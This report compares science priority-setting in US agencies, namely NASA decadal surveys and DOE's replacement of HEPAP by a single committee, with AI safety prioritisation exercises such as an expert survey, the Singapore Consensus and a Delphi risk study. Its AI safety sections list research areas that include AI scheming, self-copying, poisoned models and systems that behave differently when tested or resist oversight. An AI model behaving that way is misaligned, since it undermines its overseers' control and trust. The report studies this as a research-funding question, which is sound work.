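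A separate 2025 law made it easier for Congress to protect science by giving NASA another $10 billion over six years, mainly for human spaceflight. For fiscal 2027, however, the House committee made a trade-off. The table gives each division's budget in millions of dollars.

| Division | 2026 request | 2026 law | 2027 House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary science | 1,892 | 2,541 | 2,500 |
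| Earth science | 1,033 | 2,153 | 1,325 |
| Astrophysics | 523 | 1,595 | 1,485 |
| Heliophysics (the Sun and its effects) | 433 | 875 | 625 |
| Biological and physical sciences | 25 | 86 | 65 |
| Total | 3,905 | 7,250 | 6,000 |

The House committee kept NASA's overall budget level but cut science by $1.25 billion, about two-thirds of which would come from Earth science. *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that Democrats on the subcommittee objected to the science cut. In November, the Senate subcommittee proposed $7.43 billion for science, a 2.5% increase, and rejected all 53 terminations.

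Neither version is law. By 30 November, the House had passed three of the 12 spending bills for fiscal 2027 and the Senate had passed none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so they will probably write the final bill.

### Did the rankings protect NASA?

Both committees supported missions that surveys had ranked highly. The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a large space telescope, grew out of the 2020 astronomy survey's top recommendation for space. The White House requested $3.3 million for it in fiscal 2026, Congress provided $150 million, and the Senate subcommittee wants $300 million for 2027. The subcommittee also told NASA to start the planetary survey's Uranus mission.

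But a high ranking doesn't explain which missions Congress saved. In 2026 it rescued almost everything, including three Earth satellites more than 20 years old. The only item on Kiraly's list that received no money was Mars Sample Return, the top priority of the last two planetary surveys. Legislators were mainly defending the size of NASA's science programme, not scientists' priorities within it.

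In public, members of Congress also argued mostly about things other than decadal surveys. At the April hearings, Senator Jerry Moran, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee for NASA, asked for a better balance between exploration and science. His House counterpart, Hal Rogers, wanted to build on investments Congress had already made. Senator Chris Van Hollen, the senior Democrat on Moran's subcommittee, warned of a retreat from American leadership in space. None of the members MeriTalk quoted mentioned a decadal survey, but its report was short and may have left out relevant remarks. Committees have used surveys more directly at other times, as when senators treated the planetary survey's cost for Mars Sample Return as a limit.

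The Senate subcommittee also endorsed a different kind of expert panel, NASA's Senior Review, in which outside scientists regularly assess missions that have outlasted their original plans. If Congress adopts the subcommittee's language, the administration will find it harder to call an old mission low-priority without scientists' support.

Local jobs probably mattered too. Kiraly credits several members with leading the defence of NASA's budget. Van Hollen and Representative Glenn Ivey are from Maryland, which has the Goddard Space Flight Center, and Representative Dale Strong represents the area around the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. But Moran is from Kansas and Representative Don Bacon is from Nebraska, neither of which has a NASA centre. Senator Chris Coons defended a programme that supports research in states with fewer established research universities. Such programmes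 deliberately spread money around the country, which a ranking on scientific merit would not do.

Senate Republicans justified NASA's budget largely by the need to "win the race against China to the Moon" in the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the 2027 bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is mainly an argument for Artemis, which the White House also wanted to fund. It helps keep NASA's total budget high, but gives Congress little reason to save a satellite that monitors the ozone layer.

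Kiraly also credits public pressure, including nearly 85,000 messages to Congress, although his own group organised the campaign. Nobody can fully separate these influences. The surveys probably mattered most once legislators had decided to maintain the budget, because they gave legislators an agreed list of new missions to start.

### Why the Department of Energy replaced its committees

In February 2025, President Trump told agencies to eliminate unnecessary advisory committees that no law required (McKenzie, 2025, *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees*). The administration has since ended more than 100 science committees, according to a count by the journal Nature cited in KMUW's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The White House called the committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective" but did not answer questions about why it had closed particular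 ones.

The Department of Energy (DOE) terminated the High Energy Physics Advisory Panel (HEPAP) on 8 August 2025, according to a department notice. It also ended five other committees, which covered nuclear science, fusion, computing, biology and the environment, and basic energy sciences such as materials and chemistry. On 30 September it announced a single replacement, the Office of Science Advisory Committee (SCAC).

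In the Department of Energy's *DOE Establishes the Office of Science Advisory Committee* (2025), Under Secretary for Science Darío Gil said the new committee, SCAC, would help the office adapt to changes in science and address research that crosses fields "in a streamlined and flexible way". He did not identify any failure by the old committees.

A single committee does have the advantage that it can compare projects across fields. HEPAP could not say whether a new neutrino detector was worth more than a neutron source for materials scientists. When six committees each promote their own field, DOE has to make such comparisons without their advice.

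The disadvantage is a loss of specialised knowledge. Only eight of SCAC's 22 members served on the old committees, and none of the eight came from the nuclear science committee (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise*). Former advisers told Zhang they doubted whether SCAC could write rigorous long-range plans, since each of its subcommittees had only six to eight members. P5 had about 30 for particle physics alone.

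SCAC's chair, Persis Drell, used to direct the SLAC laboratory. The other members include senior scientists or executives from Nvidia, AMD and Google DeepMind, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Office of Science Advisory Committee Members*. Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips, so their employees have a stake in decisions about AI computing, much as Fermilab's employees had a stake in P5's decisions about neutrinos.

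HEPAP had also advised both DOE and NSF, but under the Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter*, SCAC advises only DOE. Particle physicists therefore lost a committee that served both agencies, although poor coordination between the agencies had already harmed CMB-S4.

A headline in AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reports that DOE's science committee "reverts structure", which suggests that DOE may already be returning to something closer to the old system.

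### How the new committee's instructions differ from P5's

In March 2026, Gil (2026) asked SCAC to rank the new and upgraded facilities "most crucial to the needs of the nation" for the next ten years.

| | P5 | SCAC's facilities ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Particle physics | All fields in DOE's Office of Science |
| Agencies that asked | DOE and NSF | DOE |
| Size of group | About 30 | Nine |
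| Time | 13 months | About eight months |
| Budget | Two yearly paths for the field's whole budget | $2 billion, $4 billion or $6 billion for new facilities over the decade |
| Main criteria | Scientific merit, readiness, cost and balance | World-leading science, national need and support for administration priorities |

The administration's priorities were the Genesis Mission for AI, quantum information, fusion, microelectronics, biotechnology, and "discovery science", which is broad enough to include particle physics. But Gil also asked for separate subcommittees on the Genesis Mission and quantum technology, and he expected both to advise the group ranking the facilities (Gil, 2026). He set up no such subcommittee for particle or nuclear physics. The next four charges listed in the Department of Energy's *Charges to the Office of Science Advisory Committee* cover microelectronics, open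 AI models for science, access to the department's facilities, and biology.

When DOE last requested advice on facilities, in 2023, it asked the old committees to judge them only on their potential for world-leading science and their readiness for construction. Berhe (2023) told the committees to explain their judgements but not to "rank order" the facilities. Gil asked the committee to choose between fields, which the 2023 request had not required, and told it which political priorities to consider.

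The nine-member subcommittee has now listed 16 projects, according to 许 (2026), in *时隔23年，美国能源部科学办公室迎来新任务清单*, which relays a report in Science. It estimated that DOE could afford about $9 billion of new projects over the decade, half as much again as Gil's highest figure. It labelled four projects urgent, and all of them match the administration's priorities:

- more computing infrastructure for AI
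- a facility where researchers can use quantum computers
- a powerful neutron source for testing fusion reactor materials
- AI automation of DOE's user facilities.

The subcommittee put the Electron-Ion Collider, a machine for studying the inside of protons, in its longest-term group. Nuclear physicists had made the collider their top priority for new construction, and Brookhaven National Laboratory had hoped to start running it within ten years. The subcommittee cited the cost, which had risen from $2.25 billion to $3.5 billion, not counting the upgrades needed to reach the intended beam strength.

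That is a good reason to reconsider the project, because $3.5 billion is nearly two-fifths of the money the subcommittee expected to be available. But the list doesn't show whether the collider would have ranked higher without the administration's criteria. SCAC could have made this clear by first ranking the projects on science, readiness and cost, then publishing a second ranking that also considered the administration's priorities.

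DOE last drew up such a list in 2003, with 28 projects from across its fields. It has completed 11 and is still building four. It cancelled only two, and both are on the new list. The rest became different projects. A list covering several fields can therefore guide an agency through changes of administration, though many of the projects may change.

### Should elected officials decide?

The democratic case for overriding a panel starts with the limits of its authority. Particle physicists know more than legislators about neutrinos, but they have no special knowledge of whether the public should pay for neutrino research, climate satellites or more police. The Senate Appropriations Committee describes having to balance science and space exploration against law enforcement, national security and economic development. No scientific panel can settle that choice on technical grounds, and voters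 can't remove a panel whose choices they dislike. The Department of Energy also told its old committees that federal officials "make all programmatic decisions", according to the department's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*.

This argument is strong when the choice is between fields. If Congress wants fewer Earth satellites and more human spaceflight, scientists can object, but a decadal survey doesn't give them the right to overrule Congress. The argument is weaker when officials call a particular telescope low-priority, because they may be judging its scientific value. If so, they should be able to explain why the relevant experts are wrong.

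The argument also doesn't favour the White House over Congress. Voters elected both, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to appropriate money. Large majorities in both chambers passed the 2026 bill that rejected most of the cuts, so overriding the administration's priorities was a democratic decision too.

Elected officials also need to make their choices openly so that voters can hold them responsible. Dreier found that the 2027 request omitted the names of most of the missions it would end, as well as NASA's spending in the last completed year. NASA also missed a March 2026 deadline for telling Congress how it would spend that year's money, and Rogers complained that this limited his committee's ability to make informed decisions.

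The main reply is that frequent changes of direction waste money. Dreier estimates the lifetime cost of the spacecraft NASA would switch off at $13.2 billion. That figure overstates the loss, because they have already produced much of the science they were built for. The loss depends on how much more science they can produce for the cost of running them.

On that basis, ending working missions often looks like poor value. Kiraly's figures include ten missions in space that the White House wanted to end in 2026, among them the Chandra X-ray telescope and New Horizons, which is beyond Pluto. Congress gave the ten a total of about $182 million. Ending them would have provided only about 5% of the savings the White House wanted, and NASA would probably never have got the missions back.

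Proposed cuts can do some damage even if Congress rejects them. About 4,000 NASA employees left in 2025 through a programme that paid them to resign, many of them while the agency was preparing for cuts that Congress later refused. In 2026, the White House requested no money for NASA's share of Europe's Rosalind Franklin Mars rover, while NASA bought a rocket to launch it. Dreier says 15 of the 53 terminations would break agreements with foreign space agencies, which may make those agencies more reluctant to depend on NASA again.

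These costs are a good reason for elected officials to change priorities gradually, and to finish projects or keep running those that already work and cost little to operate, but they don't entitle scientists to decide how much the country spends on each field. An administration that wants less Earth science could fund fewer new satellites and operate the existing ones until they wear out, which would respect the election result at a much lower cost.

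## Priority exercises already run in AI safety

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers didn't intend. Researchers test what AI systems can do, study how training shapes their behaviour, and develop methods for monitoring and controlling them.

Governments, charities and AI companies all fund AI safety research, so a panel would have no single budget to divide. Several groups have still tried to work out what the field should do first. Since 2025, a think tank has surveyed specialists, two conferences in Singapore have produced lists of priorities, and researchers have run a large Delphi study of AI risks. Some funders have also written their own agendas.

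### A survey of 105 research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has come closest to ranking the whole field. Its *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) divided technical safety research into 105 areas and asked 515 researchers to rate them between December 2024 and March 2025. Fifty-three took part, roughly half of them academics and most of the others from industry or non-profits.

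The experts chose subjects they knew and used a scale of 1 to 5 to show how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

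The researchers averaged the answers and multiplied the two averages, so the highest possible score was 25. They left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question. These were the top ten of the remaining 76, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
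| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
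| 7 | Measuring how groups of agents behave | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of groups of agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

The experts generally preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. The bottom three areas were all theoretical questions about how neural networks learn.

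Most of these scores come from very few people. Only three experts rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth. If AI specialists are about as consistent as the Norwegian grant reviewers, an average of four ratings has a reliability of only about 0.47 to 0.62. The search for hidden abilities is a safer choice for a funder, since 16 experts rated it and mostly agreed.

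The experts disagreed far more about research on how to build AI systems with formally verifiable safety. That area ranked 45th, but its 12 ratings varied so much that some experts must have rated it highly.

The researchers mainly invited people whose papers they had cited as examples of work in each area. Like members of a panel, these people may overrate their own subjects, and because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't check for this bias. They were encouraged that 52 of the 53 experts rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, but that result is less encouraging if many of the experts were rating their own work.

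All 24 areas under fairness, ethics, accountability, privacy and systems other than language models dropped out because too few experts rated them. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research dropped out for the same reason. A funder therefore can't conclude that experts thought any of these areas unimportant.

### How a vital problem can rank 44th

O'Brien and colleagues also counted eight areas that were highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. The results contain eight areas that scored at least 4 for importance and at least a full point lower for tractability:

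| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 44 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 | 41 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 | 12 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.00 | 58 |
| Protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.63 | 31 |
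| Running models in isolated, encrypted environments | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 | 23 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 12.00 | 52 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 | 39 |

Access control tied for third in importance among the 76 areas but ranked 44th by score, with 4.75 × 2.75 = 13.06. Better tests of which values a language model has learned ranked 21st, with 3.75 × 4.25 = 15.94, although the experts rated them one point lower for importance.

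Multiplying the scores would make sense if the experts had estimated how much harm solving a problem would prevent and what share of the problem a grant would solve, because the product would be the grant's benefit. Instead, they rated how strongly they agreed with a statement. An expert could strongly agree that one area would help prevent an accident that kills 200 people and that another would help prevent a pandemic that kills millions, and both areas would get a 5.

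The ranking also depends on how the answers are numbered. If the researchers had numbered the five answer options from 0 to 4, the same responses would have given access control a score of 3.75 × 1.75 ≈ 6.6, and it would have dropped from 44th to 48th.

The ranking also depends on the survey's choice of $10 million as the funding amount. Suppose the experts rated the tractability of access control at 4.25 for a government investment of $100 million. Its score would then be 20.19, level with the third-ranked area. A survey built around one small sum favours work that is cheap to advance, whereas critics may suspect panels like P5 of favouring large projects.

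O'Brien and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend separate, larger security programmes lasting two to five years, but funders who read only the top of the list would miss this recommendation. O'Brien and colleagues also want Congress and agencies such as NSF to consider funding the most promising areas, though NSF was facing deep cuts when they published the survey in May 2025.

### The Singapore Consensus

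On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss research priorities. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and people from several governments' AI safety institutes. The meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

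A planning committee of eight, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prepared a draft. It drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that 33 governments backed, and on 13 existing research agendas and frameworks. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers looked for points of broad agreement. They sorted the research into three parts:

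- **Risk assessment:** measuring how severe and how likely a harm is, for example through audits and tests of dangerous abilities.
- **Development:** specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and checking the result.
- **Control:** monitoring a system after its release and intervening when necessary.

The parts overlap. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could count as development or control, depending on whether it is part of the system. The overlap would matter to a funder that wanted to give each part a fixed share of its budget, though it doesn't matter much for a description of the field.

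The report doesn't rank the research. O'Brien and colleagues cite this as a reason for their survey, since no overview they knew of had tried to rank research directions. A ranking would have been harder to agree on, because companies and governments with different interests would have had to accept some of their favoured work coming last.

The report's most distinctive idea is "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors would gain from sharing. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash can frighten passengers away from both. In AI, these areas include methods for verifying what a developer has done, standards for managing risk, and agreed thresholds for when a risk requires action.

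A company that can't keep the benefits of its research to itself has a reason to let others pay for it, so research that everyone can share may be underfunded without public or pooled money. Funders can use this reasoning to identify work they could pay for together, but it doesn't show which shared project is most valuable. Companies may also hesitate to share tests that reveal how their models work.

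### What changed in 2026

A second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth part, societal resilience, which covers preparing society for misuse and failures that developers don't prevent. This had been a subsection of control in 2025, and it became a separate part because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough.

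They also describe three groups of priorities as "critical":

1. Preventing and withstanding misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse material.
2. Making open-weight models safer. Anyone can download these models and remove their safeguards, and the writers estimate that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.
3. Testing and controlling AI systems that resist oversight, including systems that behave differently when they recognise a test.

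These groups are broad enough to include much of the field. The report then lists about 35 research directions under seven policy areas, such as biological security, child safety and mental health. Some directions appear more than once. The report does not rank the directions within each area, so a funder with $10 million would still have to decide which to support first.

The report is more useful where it explains what is holding an area back. It describes the science of child safety as comparatively mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt standards and safeguards. That suggests another research grant might achieve less than a rule requiring companies to use existing methods. The report makes a similar point about AI incidents in general, saying that existing methods could have prevented many of them.

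The survey and the 2026 report agree that tests models can't fool are important. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both drew on some of the same literature. IAPS took its initial categories largely from a 2024 review by Usman Anwar and colleagues, which was also among the sources for the first Singapore report.

The two exercises also show how quickly priorities can go out of date. By 2026, AI developers were using AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and the Singapore writers wanted ways to measure the automation of AI research. Just over a year earlier, too few experts had rated such tests for IAPS to rank them. Astronomers can reasonably go ten years between surveys, but AI safety funders probably need a new one in less than two.

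### Ranking risks instead of research

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They estimated the probability that each risk would cause harm at each of five severity levels over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it.

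Two risks tied for first place, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5: AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, and competition between developers or countries. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and competition a 16.6% chance (12.0% to 21.6%). Weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information completed the top five. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures.

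Funders shouldn't take these percentages literally. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated forecasts. The risks also overlap a lot, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. For example, if an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm could fall under dangerous capabilities or weapons. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. A broadly defined risk will also tend to rank above a narrow one.

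A funder can't choose which research to support from a ranking of risks alone, even a perfect one, because the funder also needs to know how much research would reduce each risk. Suppose a $10 million research grant could reduce either one risk from 20% to 19.9% or another from 8% to 7%. If the two harms are equally bad, spending the grant on the second risk does ten times as much good, although that risk is smaller.

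Competition is an example of the difference. Safer models may do little to stop companies and countries from racing each other. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, instead recommends enforceable rules and international coordination. IAPS and the Singapore writers left policy research out of their lists. IAPS included methods for limiting the concentration of power, another of the top five risks, but too few experts rated them.

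The experts in the Delphi study also estimated each risk assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures, which gives a clue about tractability. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. This may be because people need better methods, which would be a reason to fund research, or because the obstacles are political or economic, which seems likely for inequality and unemployment.

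The experts assigned developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. The study is therefore mainly useful to people who decide what AI companies must do. It can help a research funder choose which risks to prioritize, but the funder still needs something like the IAPS survey to choose projects.

### Agendas that come with money

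A funder can avoid the problem of getting others to follow a list by writing its own. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes the technical research that this philanthropic organisation wants to support in 2026. It has three aims:

- Understand and predict misalignment, in which a system steers towards something other than what people intended.
- Develop tests and remedies that still work in unfamiliar conditions.
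- Oversee AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and manage the risks when several systems interact.

Experts from universities, industry and non-profits informed the agenda. It lists "prioritized questions" under each aim but doesn't rank them, and researchers can propose projects outside them. The agenda therefore sets the scope, and projects are chosen after the proposals arrive.

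The UK's AI Security Institute runs a larger pooled fund, the Alignment Project. By 20 February 2026, the fund had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That day, the government announced the fund's first grants to 60 projects in eight countries and said a second round would open in the summer.

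Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, and some also get computing resources and expert advice. The institute chooses which projects to fund through its existing grant process. An advisory board that includes Bengio leads the overall alignment project, whose other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

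Several of these backers build the systems the researchers study. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects the institute selects. Leaving selection to a government institute is a sensible safeguard, though companies that contribute every year could still gain influence if the fund came to depend on them.

The Alignment Project also supports work in fields such as economics, cryptography and computational complexity. OpenAI argues that independent researchers should pursue ideas that would remain useful if today's main methods stopped working. IAPS's experts had to consider progress within two years, and they tended to prefer practical testing. A funder that followed their ranking closely would probably have chosen less theoretical projects.

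Other funders have used open calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas through a call that closed in April 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues. The areas included experiments on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour.

Funders can also cover subjects that the technical exercises leave out. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, with most grants planned at between $100,000 and $2 million. Applications closed on 23 October 2026. The foundation expected to make a final decision on each application within eight weeks of receiving it, far sooner than a panel such as P5 could report.

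An agenda written by a funder reflects only the judgement of that organisation and the advisers it chose. If several funders consult the same people, they may all support the same fashionable subjects and leave the same gaps. A list of priorities from the wider field could help them notice this if they used it.

### Have funders followed the lists?

Funders already support many of the areas that the experts recommended, but this is poor evidence that the lists influenced them. Open Philanthropy made two of its funding decisions before IAPS published the survey's results, so the survey can't have caused them. Its $40 million call for proposals, which covered some of the survey's top subjects, closed the month before the results came out, and in 2024 it had announced $25 million in grants for tests of AI agents.

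The timing fits better for the Alignment Project, which the UK government announced in the summer of 2025, a few months after the first Singapore meeting. Three people from the institute and one from Schmidt Sciences took part in that meeting, so it may have affected their later plans. But the institute's own research priorities were among the 13 sources for the draft, along with agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If the institute later paid for work on the list, it may just have been following its existing plans.

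A tie in the IAPS survey allows a small test of the survey's influence. Two areas scored 17: methods for controlling AI systems that people don't trust, and transparency and communication between AI agents. IAPS put only the first on its published list of the 15 most promising areas. If funding later grew much faster for the first area than the second, the list might be the reason.

That comparison alone wouldn't be convincing, because research on controlling untrusted AI already had support from several funders and from staff at Google DeepMind and the UK institute. Researchers would need to compare more areas just above and below the cut-off and account for how fast each was growing before May 2025. Funders could make the question much easier to answer by recording why they made each grant and whether a survey or consensus report had changed their minds.

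## Whether a panel could set a shared agenda for AI safety

None of the AI safety exercises had to fit its list to a budget. A panel like P5 would have to choose a programme that someone was prepared to pay for. No one appears to have proposed such a panel for AI safety, so the comparison with particle physics is this report's own. But companies and researchers have proposed several related bodies.

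### What people have proposed instead

Some of the proposals are for scientific advice. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, by Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, called for a panel to inform policymakers and the public. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was a co-author. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argued that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, should do a similar job because nobody else was doing it properly. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI. These bodies are closer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than to P5, because their main job is to establish what experts know.

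Other proposals concern standards for AI products. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began planning one. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, according to Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

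Proposals to slow AI development come closest to needing a research agenda. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their systems more slowly so that safety work can catch up. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had little use for the time, whereas today's systems give them a great deal to study. If he is right, someone has to decide what to study first. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that included risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower overall pace, but no ranking of research. At the end of that month, OpenAI put forward a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

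Critics have so far attacked the standards body and the slowdown. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted binding international rules instead of voluntary ones, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the warnings about AI irresponsible. Gomez mainly objected to who gets to write the rules, and he could object to a research panel on the same grounds.

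Some of the developers' former employees have also spoken out. Bilal Chughtai, who used to work at Google DeepMind, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out. In the remarks CNA quotes, he doesn't say which research should come first.

### How the conditions compare

| Condition | Particle physics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| A funder that asks and can act | Two agencies commission P5 and pay for most of what it ranks | Many funders with separate budgets |
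| Costly shared facilities | Most of the new projects | Computing, access to models and places to test them |
| Agreed criteria | Scientific merit, then readiness and cost | Experts disagree about the criteria |
| Comparable costs | Estimates for each large project | One assumed sum for every research area |
| A slow-moving field | Facilities take over a decade to design and build | AI abilities may double every few months |

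Britain's AI Security Institute is the most obvious candidate to fund a panel. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute could commission a panel and promise to spend some of its own money on the priorities the panel chooses. It couldn't promise the same for the charities and companies that contribute to its Alignment Project, let alone for the research that developers do on their own systems.

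Responsibility is more scattered in the United States. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six technology companies that signed an accord with the White House agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and adopt minimum internal controls a month later. CNA lists no shared research budget among the milestones. New York is setting up its own centre to test frontier systems independently, according to Daws's *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (2026).

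AI safety relies less on shared facilities than particle physics does. P5 argues that no single nation has the money, staff and technical capacity to tackle all the most pressing questions in particle physics. In AI safety, the Alignment Project's typical grant is at most £1 million. A funder can support many projects of that size without asking the whole field to choose between them, and it loses little if one fails.

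The experts also don't agree on what makes a project good. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied importance by tractability and left out policy work. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, prioritized AI policy advocacy over technical research, mainly because far fewer people were working on advocacy. He also looked for ways to make advanced AI go well for animals, which most technical agendas don't consider. A panel whose members took both approaches would have to agree on what to measure before it could rank anything.

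Costs are hard to compare too. O'Brien and colleagues asked about the same amount, $10 million, for every research area, and nobody has independently estimated how much each area needs. Engineers could estimate the cost of a computing cluster from its hardware and electricity, but not the cost of a mathematical proof that nobody knows how to write.

### What happens to a list in 13 months

Physicists could wait 13 months for P5's report because their field's priorities change slowly. P5 revised its main scientific questions between 2014 and 2023, but its first priority in 2023 was still to finish and run projects the field had already started.

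Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks the best systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(13/4), or about 9.5, in 13 months, so AI systems that could do one-hour tasks when a panel received its charge would be able to do tasks of more than nine hours by the time the panel reported.

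This figure depends heavily on the doubling time. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would give a factor of only 3.6. The measurements also come mostly from software and computer security, and the trend could slow. Amodei thinks it has instead sped up since about the summer of 2026, because AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors.

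Funders then need time to act on the report. The Alignment Project made its first grants roughly seven months after its launch. If a funder waited for a panel as slow as P5 and then took seven months to make grants, researchers would receive money after 20 months. With a four-month doubling time, task length would grow 32-fold in that period.

However, a list goes out of date more slowly than these numbers suggest. Experts put tests for deception near the top of the IAPS survey in early 2025, and such tests were still a priority at the Singapore meeting in May 2026. Task length grew about elevenfold in between, based on the estimate that it doubles every four months. Some questions get more urgent as systems improve, so a panel could identify them early and still be right a year later. It would have more trouble identifying questions that few people had thought of.

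### Could a yearly or rolling panel keep up?

The obvious response is to run the panel faster and more often. The table shows how much task length would grow after the experts gather their evidence. The first figure in each pair is the growth by the day their list appears, and the second is the growth by the day before a new list replaces it.

| Process | Age of the evidence | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
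|---|---|---|---|
| 13-month panel, new list every two years | 13 to 37 months | 9.5 to 600 times | 3.6 to 39 times |
| Four-month panel, new list every year | 4 to 16 months | 2 to 16 times | 1.5 to 5 times |
| One-month survey, new list every quarter | 1 to 4 months | 1.2 to 2 times | 1.1 to 1.5 times |

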